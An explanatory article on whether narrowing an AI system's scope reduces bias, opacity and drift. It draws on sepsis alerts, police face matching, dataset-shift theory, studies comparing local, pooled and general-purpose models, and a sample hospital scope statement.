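# Does narrowing an AI system's use reduce bias, opacity and drift?

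## Narrow AI, scope of use, bias, opacity and drift

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that does one defined job. Examples include a hospital program that estimates which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a police program that compares a photograph with a database of faces. The international vocabulary for the field, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), contrasts narrow AI with general AI, which handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. The closest thing to general AI in everyday use is the general-purpose model, usually a large language model, which attempts any task a user describes.

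The border between narrow and general-purpose systems is disputed. An organisation can build a general-purpose model into an application that does only one thing, such as summarising witness statements. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a paper about policing, argues that the result is still a general-purpose system, because every application keeps the model's learned biases and open-ended prose. The ISO/IEC definition is based on the tasks a system addresses, so it would seem to count such an application as narrow. It is simplest to call a system narrow if its makers built it for one defined task or its users have confined it to one, and to say separately when it contains a general-purpose model.

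Organisations are often advised to keep their AI systems narrow, including in the AI risk management playbook from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST reasons that a narrow scope tends to make risks easier to map, measure and manage. An open-ended chatbot on the public internet can go wrong in too many ways to list, whereas an organisation can check a chatbot that gives templated replies along a fixed path. Making risks easier to see and handle does not necessarily reduce them, so the claim that narrowing reduces risk needs separate evidence. Relins and Birks think narrow systems are easier to assure, but they concede that the record of such systems in criminal justice shows that narrowness does not guarantee safety.

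### What "narrowing" can mean

Under one heading, NIST suggests narrowing the regions where a system runs, the time between retrainings and the opportunities for misuse. The advice is easier to test when these kinds of narrowing are considered separately.

Narrowing the task means giving the system fewer jobs or fewer possible outputs. Evaluators can then define a correct output in advance, count the errors, and compare the counts between groups of people, but none of this reduces the number of errors.

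An organisation can also restrict the people and settings without changing the task. For example, it might permit the same sepsis score only for adults, in one hospital, for one year. A system's scope of deployment is the task, people, places, period and conditions for which an organisation permits its use. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over time, so a medical model's performance will differ too. Restricting a system to one hospital removes some of that variation and makes local validation (testing on data from the place of use) manageable, but the hospital itself can still change. The restriction also leaves fewer patients in each group, which makes unfair differences between groups harder to detect.

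The model itself can also be narrowed, with fewer inputs, fewer parameters or a smaller training set. A sufficiently small model is less opaque because a person can read it line by line. The effect of a narrower training set is less clear. According to *One-class support vector machines for detecting population drift*, developers of diagnostic models typically train them on specific, narrow groups of patients who match the intended users, so that good results in training carry over to the clinic. The match lasts only as long as the clinic's patients stay the same. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* cites earlier work by the same team on delirium, sepsis and kidney injury, in which more diverse patient populations produced models that generalised better. A model trained on a narrow group may therefore work well at first but worse as the patients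 change.

A system can be narrow in one of these ways and broad in another. The face matcher that British police use has a single task but operates nationwide. A general-purpose model that only summarises one clinic's letters has a narrow task and setting, but the model itself is enormous. A finding that "narrow systems" were fairer or steadier is of little use without knowing which kind of narrowing produced it, because each kind may affect bias, opacity and drift differently.

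### The three risks

Bias here means a systematic difference between groups in a system's errors or in the burdens it imposes. The police face matcher is an example. It compares a photograph with stored images, gives each pair a similarity score, and reports a match if the score meets a set threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), ran searches for people who were not in the test database, so any reported match was false. At a threshold of 0.8, the program returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. For Black female subjects the figure was 9.9%.

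At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the program also missed more of the right people. With no threshold, it had ranked the right person first in nearly every search where that person was in the database. At 0.9 it found the right person in 91.9% of those searches, with rates of 98% for Asian, 91% for White and 87% for Black subjects. One system with one task thus had different biases at different settings. The false matches burden people whose custody photographs are on file. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, police run about 25,000 such searches a month, and officers must check every candidate by eye before acting. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm.

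Opacity is the lack of a reliable account of why a system produced a given output. Relins and Birks point out that when a language model summarises the risk a suspect poses and gives reasons, the officer reading the summary cannot tell whether those reasons led to the assessment or are a plausible explanation written afterwards. A narrow system can be just as opaque if it calculates a risk score from millions of numerical weights and gives no reasons.

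Drift is change over time in a system's inputs, in the outcomes, or in the relation between them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) followed the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used sepsis score, as COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks before the hospitals' first cases, the score set off alerts for 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it set off alerts for 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The hospitals in the study had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may well have been correct, but Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy.

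Their figures therefore show drift but not performance decay, the loss of accuracy or calibration that drift can cause. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports such decay in a model trained to predict sepsis from intensive-care records of 2008–2010. Per 100 admissions, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms on patients from 2017–2019 than on patients from 2008–2010.

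### Measuring performance: 1,000 invented patients

Suppose a sepsis score gives each of 1,000 patients one of three probabilities, and doctors later record who had sepsis. Testers check each prediction against the recorded outcome, which is called the label.

| Probability from the system | Patients | Had sepsis | Did not | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
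| 30% | 200 | 36 | 164 | 18% |
| 4% | 700 | 14 | 686 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If the hospital sets the threshold at 30%, the system flags the top two rows: 86 patients with sepsis (true positives) and 214 without it (false positives). It misses 14 patients with sepsis (false negatives) and correctly does not flag the other 686 patients (true negatives). At a threshold of 70%, it flags only the top row. Four measures describe the difference between the two thresholds.

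| Measure | Meaning | Threshold 30% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with sepsis whom the system flags | 86/100 = 86% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone | 686/900 = 76% | 850/900 = 94% |
| False positive rate | Share of patients without sepsis whom it flags | 214/900 = 24% | 50/900 = 6% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who have sepsis | 86/300 = 29% | 50/100 = 50% |

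Neither threshold is correct in itself. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that the choice must rest on medical grounds. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors who recommend advanced surgery at a probability of 10% or more accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a patient needed. Overall accuracy does not show this trade-off. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 900 of the 1,000 patients above.

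AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking and needs no threshold. Pairing each of the 100 patients who had sepsis with each of the 900 who did not gives 90,000 pairs. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in 67,196 pairs, and the scores are equal in 18,008. Counting each tie as half gives 76,200 out of 90,000, an AUROC of 0.85. Chance would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

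The system is poorly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities do not match the observed frequencies. Only half of the patients with a score of 70% had sepsis, and the probabilities add up to 158 expected cases where there were 100. A model can easily rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would not change its AUROC, but would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold for advanced surgery. They add that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

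### How drift happens

Write X for the inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and Y for the outcome. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in P(X,Y), the joint probability of inputs and outcomes. That probability factorises in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Each form of drift is a change in one of these factors.

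The inputs can change, which alters P(X) and is called covariate shift. For example, a hospital might start to admit more patients over 80 while the risk at any given age stays the same. A perfect model would still give every patient the right probability, but *Shift Happens* warns that real, imperfect models can get worse. If a model was always weak on very old patients, its average performance falls as their share rises.

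Prior probability shift, or label shift, is a change in how often the outcome occurs, P(Y). If sepsis becomes half as common in the invented hospital, with 50 cases per 1,000, but patients with and without it look the same as before, sensitivity at the 30% threshold stays at 86% and the false positive rate at 24%. The AUROC doesn't change either. But the positive predictive value drops from 29% to 16%, and the share of patients with a score of 70% who have sepsis drops from 50% to 32%. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would miss these changes. A pandemic has the opposite effect. As *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes, the same symptoms then indicate the disease with a higher probability.

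Finally, the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y|X), can change in a way that a new outcome frequency alone does not explain. This is called concept shift or concept drift. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* gives the example of a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) write in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* that new treatment guidelines can have a similar effect. *Shift Happens* rates this form of shift as hard to adapt to because the relation has changed in an unknown way.

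These forms of drift are harder to separate in a hospital than in theory. Al-Horani and Tadesse list new laboratory instruments as a cause of changed inputs. But if the new instrument reads higher than the old one, a given reading no longer means the same thing, so P(Y|X) changes too. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* drops the usual assumption that the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed when the inputs change, because an unmeasured factor can affect both the inputs and that relation.

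Moving a system to a new hospital can immediately change the same quantities. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* calls this "setting drift" and distinguishes it from change over time. It is better treated as a change of scope, because someone decides to move the system, whereas drift happens without a decision.

### A question that evidence can answer

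A study can determine whether narrowing an AI system's use works only if it specifies what is being compared. In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) borrow the term "estimand" from clinical trials, where it means the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. They ask testers to specify the prediction task, the models under comparison, the performance criteria, the clinical context, the patients and the technical requirements. Among 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to test a model on outside data, they found that only 55.6% described specifically what kind of transfer they were testing.

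The comparator for a narrow system might be a general-purpose model, the same system with a wider scope, or staff working without a system, and a narrow system could easily beat one of these and lose to another. The comparison should cover each group within the scope, and arguably also the people a narrower scope leaves out. It should also account for when each system was trained. Alpers and Westphal describe a model that learned from records of 1990–2000 and then stayed fixed, so its data grew older every year. Retraining it yearly on the latest ten years of records would have kept the age of its data constant. A study that retrained only its narrow system would largely be measuring the effect of retraining.

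One way to test the effect of narrowing the sepsis score's use would be to compare restricting it to adult wards in one hospital with using it on every ward of every hospital in the chain. The test would measure whether the restricted use led to a smaller gap in sensitivity between ethnic groups and a smaller loss of calibration over the two years after launch. Opacity needs a separate test of whether the reasons offered for a score match what produced it. More generally, any claim that a narrower scope lowers one of these risks needs to specify what it is compared with, for whom the risk is lower and over what period.

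## Choosing between a narrow, a local and a general model

An organisation that wants a prediction or an assessment from AI can buy a narrow system trained on records from many places, train one only on its own records, or give the task to a general-purpose model. Relins and Birks argue for narrow systems on the grounds that a fixed task allows an organisation to measure accuracy and bias, explain outputs and hold someone accountable.

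Their reasoning starts with how developers build such a system. To train a model that estimates whether someone will reoffend, developers must first define reoffending and collect past cases with known outcomes. Training reduces the gap between the model's predictions and those outcomes, so developers can calculate an error rate before anyone uses the system. Testers can split that rate by ethnicity, sex or age, and search the training records for the source of any difference. Because the inputs are a fixed list, testers can also vary them to see which ones change the score. Since the output is only a score, an organisation can state where the system's contribution ends and the officer's decision begins.

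A general-purpose model that writes an assessment of a suspect offers none of this by default. There is no agreed correct version to compare the text with, and the text can mislead by omitting evidence even if every sentence is true. Its bias may lie in word choice, such as describing people from one ethnic group as "aggressive" and people from another as "distressed". An officer who wants to verify the assessment has to redo the analysis, which defeats the purpose of the system. Relins and Birks therefore recommend "technological parsimony", which means using a narrow tool wherever the data and expertise to build one exist, and documenting the reasons for any exception.

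### Is a measurable system a safer one?

Relins and Birks concede that some narrow systems have failed, including face analysis software and reoffending scores. An easily measured task reduces harm only if someone measures the system's performance and acts on the result. The police face matcher's task was always easy to measure, but that could not help the people it falsely matched until someone tested the system and responded to the results.

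Measurability also depends more on the task than on the model. If a hospital asks a general-purpose model for the probability that a patient will need intensive care, testers can score its answers the same way as a purpose-built model's. The argument is strongest for open-ended text, which is difficult but not impossible to measure. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a study of AI for policing, checked what models reported from officers' body-worn video. The evidence did not support 13.6% to 29.5% of the reported events, and the models wrongly attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of utterances. Checking a narrow tool is simpler. When KnifeHunter, another system in the study, proposes a match for a knife, an analyst can compare the two.

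To protect privacy, the researchers did not record the demographics of the people in the footage, so they could not tell whether the model was biased, with errors falling more heavily on some groups. This gap came from the test data, so a narrow system tested on the same footage would have had it too.

Preferring measurable systems means preferring known risks to unknown ones. This is sensible when people's liberty is at stake, but it does not settle whether narrower systems make fewer errors. Both theory and a growing number of direct comparisons address that question.

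### What theory predicts

The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a model that learns in one domain and works in another, where a domain is a population of inputs together with the rule that links inputs to outcomes. Two hospitals would be two domains. For yes-or-no predictions, they prove that

error in use ≤ error in the training domain + ½ × distance between the domains + λ

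The full version adds an allowance for having to estimate the distance from a limited sample.

The distance between the training hospital and the new one depends on the rules that the model could have learned. Any two of these rules disagree about some share of the patients at each hospital. The distance is twice the largest difference between those two shares, over all pairs of rules. It is large if the new hospital has many more patients of a kind on which plausible rules disagree. Calculating it requires inputs but no outcomes. In practice, testers estimate it by mixing records from both hospitals and training a second model to guess where each record came from. More accurate guesses indicate a larger distance.

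The last term, λ, measures disagreement between the domains. It is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve across the two hospitals, and it is large when the same inputs go with different outcomes at each.

The proof has three steps. First, the model's error rate in use is at most the best joint rule's error rate there plus the rate at which the two disagree there. Second, that disagreement rate exceeds the rate in the training domain by at most half the distance between the domains. Third, the disagreement rate in the training domain is at most the sum of the two error rates there. For example, if a model has a 10% error rate on patients in the training domain, half the distance is 5 percentage points, and the best joint rule has error rates of 3% in one domain and 4% in the other, then the model's error rate in use is at most 10 + 5 + 3 + 4 = 22%.

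The terms correspond roughly to the forms of drift. The distance reflects changes in the inputs, P(X), while λ also reflects changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y|X). Tian's slides on an earlier version of the bound (*Lecture 2*, 2024) label the matching terms "covariate shift" and "posterior drift". A hospital can estimate the distance before it switches a system on, but it cannot estimate λ without outcomes for its own patients. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough outcome data of their own would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) states that there is no hope of successful adaptation if λ is large. Two hospitals may therefore have nearly identical inputs and still need different models.

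The effect of narrowing depends on what an organisation narrows:

- Restricting a system to the people and places in its training data shrinks the distance and removes the disagreement between places from λ. It does not bring λ to zero. Even if the two domains are identical, λ is twice the error of the best available rule, because some outcomes are unpredictable from the inputs. Next year's patients are also a new domain, so the terms can grow again while the scope stays the same.
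- Simplifying the model leaves fewer rules that it could have learned. The distance can only fall or stay the same, since there are fewer pairs of rules to disagree. But the best joint rule now comes from a shorter list, so λ can only rise or stay the same.
- Narrowing the task has no term of its own. The bound already assumes a single yes-or-no task, and some such tasks are much harder than others.
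- Training on fewer records affects how well the model learns in the first place, and this can cancel the benefit of a closer match.

The bound is an upper limit on error, and it is often loose. When Ben-David and colleagues applied it to product reviews, the estimated distance from book or DVD reviews to clothing reviews was enough by itself to push the limit above 50%, the error rate of a coin toss. The bound also concerns average error, so a tester could treat each ethnic group as a separate domain. Most patients may closely resemble those in a model's training data, while patients from a group that was rare in that data may differ from them considerably.

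### The cost of small data

Suppose that 10% of a hospital's patients develop a complication. An estimate from the pooled records of many hospitals is 12%, because complication rates differ at the other hospitals. More pooled records will not remove that 2-point error. Estimates from the hospital's own records are right on average, but an estimate from a small sample can be off by chance. The typical size of this chance error, the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of patients. For 200 patients this is √(0.1 × 0.9/200), or about 2.1 percentage points. For 2,000 patients it is about 0.7.

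| Patients in the local estimate | Typical error, local | Typical error, pooled | Typical error, best mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 2.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 0.6 points |

The local estimate becomes better than the pooled one at 225 patients, where its standard error is exactly 2 points. A weighted average of the two is better than either. The best average gives the local estimate 47% of the weight with 200 patients and 90% with 2,000. A real hospital would have to guess these weights, since it does not know how wrong the pooled estimate is.

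The example also shows how local training can affect bias. Suppose that a minority makes up a tenth of the patients, has the same 10% complication rate, and gets the same pooled estimate of 12%. A hospital with 2,000 patients has only 200 minority patients. Its local estimate is about three times as accurate as the pooled one for patients as a whole, but slightly less accurate than the pooled one for the minority. The hospital would need more than 2,250 patients for the local estimate to be better for both.

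A prediction model has to learn many quantities at once, so it needs much more data than this. Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) calculated in *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* that each hospital needed 7,300 to 8,800 patients for a model with 52 inputs and an outcome that affected 6% to 7% of patients.

Ben-David and colleagues derive a similar threshold for whole models. According to their bound, local data alone are best once the number of local examples with known outcomes reaches d/A², where d measures the model's complexity and A is the total divergence between the domains, including λ. Their illustration uses values close to those in their review experiment, where a simple model judged from 1,600 words and word pairs whether a review was positive. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 local reviews. A mix of local and outside reviews is usually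 best below that number, but above it even an infinite supply of outside reviews would make the bound worse. If the divergence were half as large, the threshold would be four times as high, about 12,500.

So local training should work better when a place is unusual, has plenty of records and uses a simple model. The threshold minimises an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself, although the bound and the error followed similar curves in the review experiment.

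### Records from one hospital or from many

Models trained at one hospital usually rank patients less well at another. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a 2025 review of models for intensive care, found that AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 at outside hospitals, frequently in models from a single centre. Only about a third of the studies had tested their models on outside data. *Combining mass spectrometry and machine learning models*, a 2026 study of antibiotic resistance at three Italian centres, found that AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.86 when models were tested at their own centre and generally lower at the others. The model from Rome performed best at other centres, probably because Rome had the largest and most varied dataset.

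These losses are a good reason to use a local model only at the hospital it was built for, but they do not show that it is the best choice there. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting acute kidney injury after heart surgery. The researchers used 43,926 operations at 23 US hospitals between January 2014 and February 2020. They trained one model on all the records and a separate model for each hospital with enough cases, then tested the models on operations from the following two years. The task, the 426 inputs and the type of model were the same for all of them, so the comparison isolates the effect of narrower training data.

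The local models had an AUROC of 0.770 and the pooled model 0.856. These figures cover slightly different sets of hospitals, because some had too few cases to train a local model, but in the hospital-by-hospital results the local model was not the best option at any of the 23 hospitals. Small hospitals gained most from pooling, and the largest gained very little. Five hospitals could not train a local model for the main outcome, and at four of them the pooled model's AUROC was above 0.80. Combining just four hospitals produced about half of the total gain.

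Hospitals that cannot share records could get much of the benefit by sharing their trained models instead. Cao and colleagues combined the local models' predictions and got an AUROC of 0.826. They checked calibration only for all the hospitals together, so the pooled model may still be poorly calibrated at a particular hospital.

Dam and colleagues got a different result in the Netherlands. Three hospitals there use a tool that helps doctors decide when patients can leave intensive care by estimating their risk of returning or dying within seven days. Each hospital has its own version. The researchers trained a model on each hospital's patients and another on the combined records of Maasstad and OLVG, two large teaching hospitals. They tested every model at all three hospitals, including Amsterdam's university hospital, whose records were not used to train the combined model.

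| AUROC of a model trained at | Tested at Maasstad | Tested at OLVG | Tested at Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.697 |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.740 | 0.705 |
| Amsterdam | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.765 |
| Maasstad and OLVG | 0.709 | 0.740 | 0.711 |

In Amsterdam, the local model was clearly better than the pooled one, but Amsterdam had contributed no data to the pool. At Maasstad and OLVG, which had contributed data, the two models performed equally well. The hospitals were also much larger than most of those in the American study. Amsterdam alone had 15,328 patients for a model with 52 inputs, whereas Cao and colleagues had an average of about 1,900 training cases per hospital for a model with 426 inputs. The two studies are therefore compatible. A hospital's own records are valuable, and other hospitals' records help most when it has few of its own.

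In the Dutch study, the outside models also overestimated the risk for Amsterdam's heart surgery patients. They predicted that between 6.0% and 8.5% would return or die, but only 2.2% did. The pooled model ranked patients almost as well as the local model, both within that group (AUROC 0.759 against 0.773) and among all other patients (0.666 against 0.681). Most of the overall gap therefore seems to come from scoring heart surgery patients too high relative to everyone else. Dam and colleagues had deliberately left the models uncalibrated, and recalibrating them for each type of patient might have fixed much of the problem without local training.

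Older and smaller studies had similar results. *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients* (Johnson, Pollard and Naumann, 2018) found that a single model trained on data from many American hospitals worked well at other hospitals, even compared with a model retrained on each hospital's data. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) suggests one reason is that training on more hospitals raises the chance that at least one resembles the next hospital to use the model. But more sites do not guarantee a better model. In *ActiTect*, which screens for a sleep disorder using recordings of movement, the multi-centre model had about the same AUROC at outside centres as the single-centre model and slightly lower balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity).

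A model trained on broad data can also fail when that data differs from the data it is used on. *CardioMeta* (2026) took a model that had learned to predict diabetes, high blood pressure and heart disease from a national health survey and applied it to hospital records. Ranking and overall accuracy dropped sharply. The hospital patients were sicker, and the labels came from medical records rather than standard survey measurements. Limited further training on the hospital's records recovered part of the loss.

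### Does pooling help every group?

Average results can hide losses for particular groups. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from each of 12 American hospitals. They then added 1,000 more patients, either from the same hospital or from one of the others, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group.

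At one hospital, adding records from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but reduced it for nearly every combination involving patients in the "Other" category. At another, accuracy rose overall and for White patients but sometimes fell considerably for Black patients, even when the extra records came from the same hospital. More local data generally helped, but it was typically not the best addition. Some of this variation is probably noise, since each test used only 400 patients and would have included few from the smaller groups.

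Common rules for choosing the extra data did not reliably improve accuracy for a group: adding records from the hospital with the highest share of that group, the one with the most members of it, or the one whose patients most resembled the local ones. Accuracy was more closely related to whether the model flagged the right proportion of a group, partly because a model that flags 10 percentage points too many of a group must be wrong about at least 10% of that group. The best results for groups came from combining extra data with recalibration. Tan and colleagues give an organisation worried about bias no general reason to prefer either local or pooled training, so it would have to test both on each group.

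### Broad pretraining and change over time

A model can also have broad training and a narrow task. Developers first train it on the full coded histories of many patients, typically to predict which diagnoses, tests and drugs will come next. They then add a small component for each outcome they want to predict. Researchers call the broadly trained part a foundation model. It is not a general-purpose model, so these studies test the effect of narrow training rather than of a narrow task.

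In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches at Stanford's hospitals. Both used a simple regression to predict death in hospital, a long stay, readmission within 30 days and transfer to intensive care. One regression worked directly from items in the patient's record, and the other from a pretrained model's summary of that record. The researchers trained both on admissions from 2009–2012 and tested them on admissions up to 2021.

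On the tasks where ranking got worse with time, AUROC fell by an average of 3% with pretraining and 7% without it after five to nine years. For transfers to intensive care, the losses by 2017–2021 were 3.3% with pretraining and 8.0% without it. For readmission, the pretrained version lost more than the task-specific one, 7.3% compared with 4.4%. Calibration results were mixed, and the pretrained version was sometimes worse. The pretrained version is also more opaque, because the pretrained model reduces a patient to 800 numbers with no obvious clinical meaning, while a regression on recorded items gives each item a visible weight.

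The more recent *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) tested such a model at a children's hospital in Toronto and a general hospital in Boston. The model had been pretrained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. Its predictions of eight outcomes at each hospital were compared with those of task-specific models trained only on local records.

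| Mean AUROC over eight outcomes | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Local task-specific models | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model, with a local component for each outcome | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| The same, after further pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

The differences between the top two rows could be due to chance, but the Stanford model's advantage after further pretraining was statistically significant at both hospitals. Its probabilities were also better calibrated than the local models'. Its largest advantage was for outcomes with few examples. After further pretraining, it needed only 128 labelled patients per outcome to match local models trained on all the available data.

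The local models were still better at predicting one outcome, long stays, in both cities. In Toronto, the local model's AUROC was 0.866, against 0.839 for the Stanford model even after further pretraining. Length of stay may depend more than the other outcomes on how a particular hospital operates, although the study did not test this. Performance at a new hospital also depended on where a model was pretrained. The Stanford model did better than the Toronto model in Boston, and better than the Boston model in Toronto. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (2025) likewise predicts difficulties when such models are used at hospitals with different practices, and reports that further training can reduce the loss in performance.

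### Specialised models against general-purpose ones

Narrow systems had a large advantage in early comparisons with language models. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with models trained on local records. One task was to predict which patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and the other was to predict which emergency patients at a Boston hospital would need intensive care within 24 hours. The local models had AUROCs of 0.847 on the first task and 0.894 on the second, compared with 0.629 and 0.602 for GPT-4. Showing GPT-4 five examples of similar patients barely helped, and its probabilities were badly calibrated.

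Yet GPT-4 had the smallest gaps between groups defined by race, sex and age. Brown and colleagues measured differences in true and false positive rates, and in how often the models gave a positive prediction. A coin toss would be perfectly fair on these measures because it treats every group alike, and a model barely better than chance can score well for much the same reason. Gaps between groups are therefore informative only alongside the error rate for each group.

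GPT-4 dates from 2023, so we can learn little about current models from these results. *ClinicRealm*, a 2026 benchmark that included newer reasoning models, provides evidence against the assumption that language models are generally worse than specialised ones at clinical prediction. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, also found a much smaller gap between the two. They predicted which patients would return to an emergency department and be admitted within nine days of going home, an outcome that affected only about 1% of visits. A language model summarised each patient's notes and structured records, then estimated the risk.

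At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.746, against 0.723 for the best local model. Gemini's advantage held both for patients with few other illnesses and for patients with many. At Vanderbilt, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini reached 0.789, but a simple regression on structured records reached 0.799. The Vanderbilt difference could easily be due to chance, as the sample included only 106 returning patients. Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured records already contained most of the useful information, so the notes added less.

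The two kinds of model also made different mistakes. Of 231 returning patients in a shared New York test set, both models caught 134 and both missed 29. The language model alone caught 30, and the local model alone caught 38. Although the language model had the higher AUROC, it therefore caught fewer returning patients at the chosen thresholds, 164 compared with 172.

This study is a useful test of Relins and Birks's argument. The system's final output was a single probability, so the researchers could measure its errors like those of any narrow system. But about 24% of Gemini's intermediate summaries contained at least one clinical fact that the records did not support. Relins and Birks would still class the whole system as general-purpose. Their rule helps here because a hospital that looked only at the AUROC would miss the errors in the summaries, which a doctor might well read.

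The language model also needed much more computation. With three examples for each outcome, Gemini processed about 17,600 tokens (short pieces of text) per visit and took more than a second. The local models took about a millisecond, and training and running them took under three minutes at each hospital. Because local models need so little computation, Liu and colleagues recommend that hospitals test one on their own structured records before deploying a language model. If the simple model already ranks patients well, as at Vanderbilt, the hospital has little reason to accept the extra computation and the risk of invented facts.

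That check makes parsimony a practical rule for predictions with clear outcomes. A hospital with thousands of relevant records can train a local model and compare it with a pooled or pretrained one on the same recent patients, checking calibration and errors for each group as well as AUROC. A hospital with only a few hundred records will usually do better to start from a broader model and recalibrate it locally. For open-ended work such as summarising witness statements, there may be no narrow model to compare with. The organisation then has to choose between using a general-purpose model, which it can try to confine through instructions or further training, and leaving the work to staff.

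## Defining the scope and keeping the system within it

An organisation that has picked a model still has to set limits on its use, write them down, and keep the system within them. A scope statement is specific enough when two people reading the same patient's record would agree on whether it covers that patient. "Helps clinicians to spot deteriorating patients" is too vague, because it could cover a child in the emergency department, an adult on a surgical ward, or a decision to send someone home.

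### A scope statement for one hospital alert

Suppose an invented hospital wants to use a sepsis alert. Its statement could have seven parts.

| Part | Entry | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the probability that a patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within six hours | Testers, using later records |
| Population | Inpatients aged 18 or over who arrived at least four hours ago | Software |
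| Setting | Six general medical and surgical wards at the main site | Software |
| Input quality | Temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure from the past four hours; white cell count from the past 24 | Software |
| Permitted action | An alert prompts a nurse to assess the patient within 30 minutes. Staff may not use a low score to delay care or discharge anyone | Managers, by audit |
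| Period | Twelve months from 1 March 2027, ending early if the model or the laboratory's instruments change | The system's named owner |
| Exclusions | Maternity, intensive care and end-of-life care; patients already on treatment for sepsis | Software, if staff code these correctly |

The six-hour window defines which alerts count as correct. Without it, testers could not say whether an alert on Monday for a patient who developed sepsis on Thursday was right or wrong. The entry on input quality is easy to leave out, but a score based on yesterday's temperature doesn't reflect the patient's condition today. The last exclusion removes patients whose doctors have already ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis. These patients are easy to flag and nobody gains from the alert, so counting them would inflate the sensitivity the hospital measures.

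What staff may do with a score matters as much as which patients it covers. Among the 1,000 invented patients described earlier, a threshold of 30% left 700 without an alert, and 14 of those had sepsis. If an alert only brings a nurse to the bedside sooner, those 14 still get their routine observations. If a bed manager treats the absence of an alert as permission to discharge, some of the 14 go home with sepsis. Limits on how staff use a score are harder to enforce than limits on which patients it covers, because software can check a patient's age or ward but cannot easily check what staff conclude from the score.

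### Intended purpose, indications for use and operational design domain

Regulators and engineers already have their own forms of scope statement. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider sets this out in the instructions, technical documents and sales material, so advertising a use that the manual leaves out can widen the intended purpose. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, organisations using such a system will have to follow its instructions. An organisation that gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This rule expressly covers general-purpose systems, so a hospital that used a general chatbot for emergency triage could legally become its provider.

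In the United States, a medical device's indications for use describe the condition it diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. They limit what the manufacturer may claim, but doctors can generally use a lawfully marketed device outside its indications on their own judgement.

The engineering body SAE International defines a driverless car's operational design domain as the conditions in which its makers designed it to work, such as particular areas, road types, times of day and weather. Under SAE's scheme, a driverless car must bring itself to a safe state when it can no longer stay within its domain, without waiting for a person to take over.

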